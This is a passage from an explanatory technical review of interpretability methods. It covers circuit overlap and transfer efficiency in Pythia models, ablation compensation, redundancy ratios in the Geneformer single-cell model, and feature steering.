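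In the largest model, circuits for the rarest words contained 3.2% of all connections, compared with 2.5% for the most common words. Circuits from different frequency bands shared 36.6% of their combined connections, but circuits from the same band shared just 38.5%, so most of the difference appeared even when the condition stayed the same. Someone who extracted only one circuit per band would miss this and might conclude that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

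To measure what the remaining difference was worth, Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five conditions. They added the connections that ACDC had selected for only one condition, then measured the gain in accuracy on that condition and on the others:

transfer efficiency = (average gain on the other conditions) / (gain on the original condition)

A transfer efficiency near 1 means that the supposedly specialised connections help about as much on other conditions as on their own. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own condition and 73.3 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 0.97. The same number of random connections added only one point.

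In the *interchange test*, the researchers examined the model's activity rather than its connections. They ran the model on two prompts with different answers and copied the activity at the final position from the first run into the second. The score is the share of cases in which the second run then produced the first prompt's answer. If the model represented rare and common words in incompatible ways, copying between word-frequency bands should work less well than copying within a band.

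| Model | Circuit overlap, same band / different bands | Transfer efficiency | Interchange score, same band / different bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 / 0.763 | 0.81 | 0.466 / 0.466 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 / 0.557 | 0.93 | 0.962 / 0.962 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 / 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.984 / 0.984 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 / 0.465 | 0.94 | 0.986 / 0.985 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 / 0.366 | 0.97 | 0.968 / 0.972 |

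The scores hardly depended on the band. The smallest model scored low on both comparisons because it was often unable to do the task.

The interchange scores come from the layer where copying worked best, which was usually a late one (layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M). The model may already have computed the answer by then, so the scores show that it stores answers for rare and common words in a compatible form. They are weaker evidence that the earlier steps are the same. The transfer results are more useful for that question.

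Makou and colleagues checked that their test could detect circuits that are not interchangeable by building a task that needed two mechanisms. The first word of the prompt determined whether a small model had to copy from the prompt or answer from a table it had memorised. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall from the table depended on blocks of neurons. Transfer efficiency between these circuits was −0.056, so connections specific to one mechanism did not help the other.

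Redundancy can explain why different circuits work equally well. If a model has two routes for copying a word and either is enough, ACDC can remove one with little effect. The other then becomes essential and stays in the circuit. A small change in the input can determine which route ACDC removes. This resembles solution degeneracy, except that the alternatives are inside one trained model.

A little specialisation may remain. The selected connections helped their own condition by 1.6 to 2.9 points more than the others, which was statistically significant. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the replacement values, since it disappeared under zero ablation. But the three largest models barely worked under zero ablation, so there was almost no gain to compare. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models was about 5 to 7 points, although it was no longer significant. The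 evidence fits a mostly shared mechanism better than one with no specialisation at all.

Word frequency did clearly affect when the models settled on their final prediction. They typically did so about 80% to 90% of the way through the layers for rare words and 60% to 70% for common ones. Comparing only the circuits would miss this difference.

Pooling the models would have been misleading too. The share of connections common to every condition correlated with circuit size at 0.96 across all five models, but at an average of only 0.01 within individual models. Differences in model size produced the pooled correlation, much as differences between regions produced Robinson's large correlations.

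### How extraction choices change the result

Li and Subramani extracted a circuit for each task with each of two methods for estimating a component's effect. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, while the circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks shared 56%. Changing the method therefore changed a circuit more than changing the task did, so comparisons between studies that used different methods are hard to interpret.

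A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how it is tested. Some studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, including those the algorithm did not select. Makou and colleagues tested the connections shared by all conditions and found that this rule raised their accuracy by 22 to 85 points. A circuit can therefore appear sufficient because the test restored much of what the algorithm removed.

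The way ties are broken when ranking attention heads can make two circuits appear to share a mechanism. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models to predict steps in short logical proofs. They listed the ten most heavily used attention heads in the circuits of an ordinary model and one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero. The lists had an overlap of 0.67, but many heads had equal scores, and the program had chosen among them in numerical order, which favoured the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03.

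Some proofs combined two or more simpler rules. *Bridge* components appeared in the circuit for a combined proof but not in the circuits for its separate rules. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers, improved combined proofs most in models that had first learned both simple and combined proofs. These models also had the largest shares of bridge components, which suggested that the components helped combine rules. The researchers followed up this association with an ablation.

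The association was limited evidence because it rested on only two training conditions. The condition with the larger gain had the smaller share of bridge components (16%, compared with 34%). The ablation gave stronger evidence. In one model, removing the bridge components reduced accuracy on combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94.0%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the simpler proofs stayed above 99%. However, when Sheng and Fu compared smaller groups of bridge and other components, matched by type, layer and selection score, the difference between the groups varied by task. The full set of bridge components clearly matters, but the fact that they are bridge components may not explain all of the effect of removing them.

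### Compensation after ablation

Redundant components can all contribute before an ablation. In *compensation*, other components contribute more after the ablation and partly replace what the model lost. Makou and colleagues credit McGrath and colleagues (2023) with describing this in language models as the "Hydra effect", after the mythical monster that grew new heads. When McGrath and colleagues ablated important attention heads, backup heads partly replaced them. Other researchers found backup heads in the circuit for sentences about Mary and John, the task Li and Janson used to compare replacement values.

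Suppose head A adds 3 to the score of the correct answer and head B normally adds nothing. When a researcher ablates A, B adds 2, so the score falls by only 1. Ablating B alone has no effect, but ablating both lowers the score by 3.

| Heads ablated | A's contribution | B's contribution | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 3 |

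A's contribution of 3 and the drop of 1 from ablating it are both correct. The contribution describes the intact model, while the drop shows how much the model depends on A when B can still compensate. A researcher can use the contribution to find which head normally produces the behaviour, but disabling the behaviour requires ablating A and B together.

Compensation can also distort comparisons between conditions. If B responded only to short prompts, the measured effect of ablating A would be 1 on short prompts and 3 on long ones, even though A contributed 3 to both. The feature-by-condition interaction would be real, but it would come from B. Measuring B's contribution before and after the ablation would reveal this.

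### Removing features together in a cell model

Joint ablation is also useful for features, because an autoencoder may divide one piece of information among several. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* examined Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in about 100 million cells. The triplet experiment described earlier covered eight groups of three features. For each group, the study ablated every combination in 200 cells and measured the effects on features in the last layer. It then calculated

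redundancy ratio = |d_ABC| / (|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|)

Each d is the size of an ablation's effect on one later feature. A ratio of 1 would mean that the separate effects are additive. The average ratio was 0.59 for triplets from the same biological pathway. An earlier companion study found a median of 0.74 for 20 pairs.

Taken at face value, a ratio of 0.74 means that removing two features together has about a quarter less effect than the sum of their separate effects. Ranking features by their individual effects can therefore be a poor way to choose which ones to remove together. Suppose A and B each have an effect of 1, and C has an effect of 0.6. A and B rank highest, but if their ratio is 0.74, removing both has an effect of 1.48. Removing A and C has an effect of 1.6 if their effects add up. Zhou and colleagues' procedure of choosing each removal after making the previous ones would avoid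 this mistake.

The ratios are harder to interpret than they look, because d is a standardised measure, an average difference divided by a measure of spread. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) describes a similar procedure, which records how much each ablation changes every later feature in each cell. If d is the average of these changes divided by their standard deviation, it does not add up even when the changes do. Suppose two features cause equal average changes that vary independently from cell to cell. Removing both doubles the average but multiplies the standard deviation by only √2, so

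ratio for two features = √2 / 2 ≈ 0.71

ratio for three features = √3 / 3 ≈ 0.58

These are very close to the reported 0.74 and 0.59, although the features in the calculation do not interact. If d instead uses the ordinary spread of the later feature's activity, this explanation does not apply, and the ratios do indicate interactions.

One of the study's results also makes redundancy doubtful. If the ratio measured duplicated information, features from different pathways should have had a higher ratio than features from the same pathway. But the only triplet that mixed pathways had a ratio of 0.56, slightly below the average for same-pathway triplets. Recalculating the ratios from the raw changes would help settle the question.

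The study also shows that ablating only features people can interpret can miss some of the most influential ones. Earlier work had traced only 30 features per layer, chosen because they had clear biological labels. The new study ablated all 4,065 sufficiently active features in one layer and counted how many later features each affected. Eight of the 20 with the most effects had no biological label, about the same proportion as among all the features. However, a feature that affects many others does not necessarily improve the model's predictions.

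### Steering as a test

*Steering* means strengthening a feature and observing how the output changes. In the cell model, this multiplied the feature's strength by a factor α:

h_steered = h + (α − 1) · zⱼ · dⱼ

The study used this to test 14 features that were more active in mature immune cells than in immature ones. From the correlation, one might expect strengthening any of them to make the model treat an immature cell as more mature. The researcher multiplied each feature's strength by five in immature cells and measured whether the predicted gene activity moved towards that of mature cells.

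On average, only five of the 14 features shifted cells towards maturity, while nine shifted them away from it. All three features from the last layer shifted every cell towards maturity, but only two of the 11 from earlier layers did so on average. Except in the last layer, the fact that a feature's activity increased with maturity was therefore a poor guide to its effect on the output.

The study concludes that a feature's layer determines the direction of its effect. This is plausible for the last layer, whose activity leads almost directly to the output, but the conclusion rests on only three features. The effects were tiny, with average shifts of at most about 0.003 in a measure based on the similarity between patterns. A control experiment that steered features that don't track maturity, matched for strength and layer, would show whether shifts of this size are unusual.

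Steering and ablation can give conflicting estimates of a feature's importance. If a feature's effect is already at its limit, strengthening the feature changes nothing, although removing it could do great damage. Strengthening a feature fivefold can also create activity that the later layers have never received, which reintroduces the problem of spoofing.

The direction of the effect may also depend on the input. Hoang and colleagues ablated the same feature in many contexts and compared how the model's scores for every possible next word changed. They scaled each set of changes to length 1, giving a list v for each context, and calculated

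consistency = average of vᵢ · vₖ over all pairs of different contexts

The result is 1 if ablation always changes the scores in the same direction. It is close to 0 if the directions are unrelated, but also if half the effects are exactly opposite to the other half across many contexts. Hoang and colleagues therefore used further tests to distinguish these cases.

Few features had one consistent effect. Features linked to facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects within a small range of directions, while features linked to copying and other in-context tasks mostly had scattered effects. A useful copying feature should have scattered effects, since it should favour a different word whenever the prompt contains a different word to copy. Its steering effect could therefore look close to zero when averaged over many prompts, even if the model relied on the feature every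 time.
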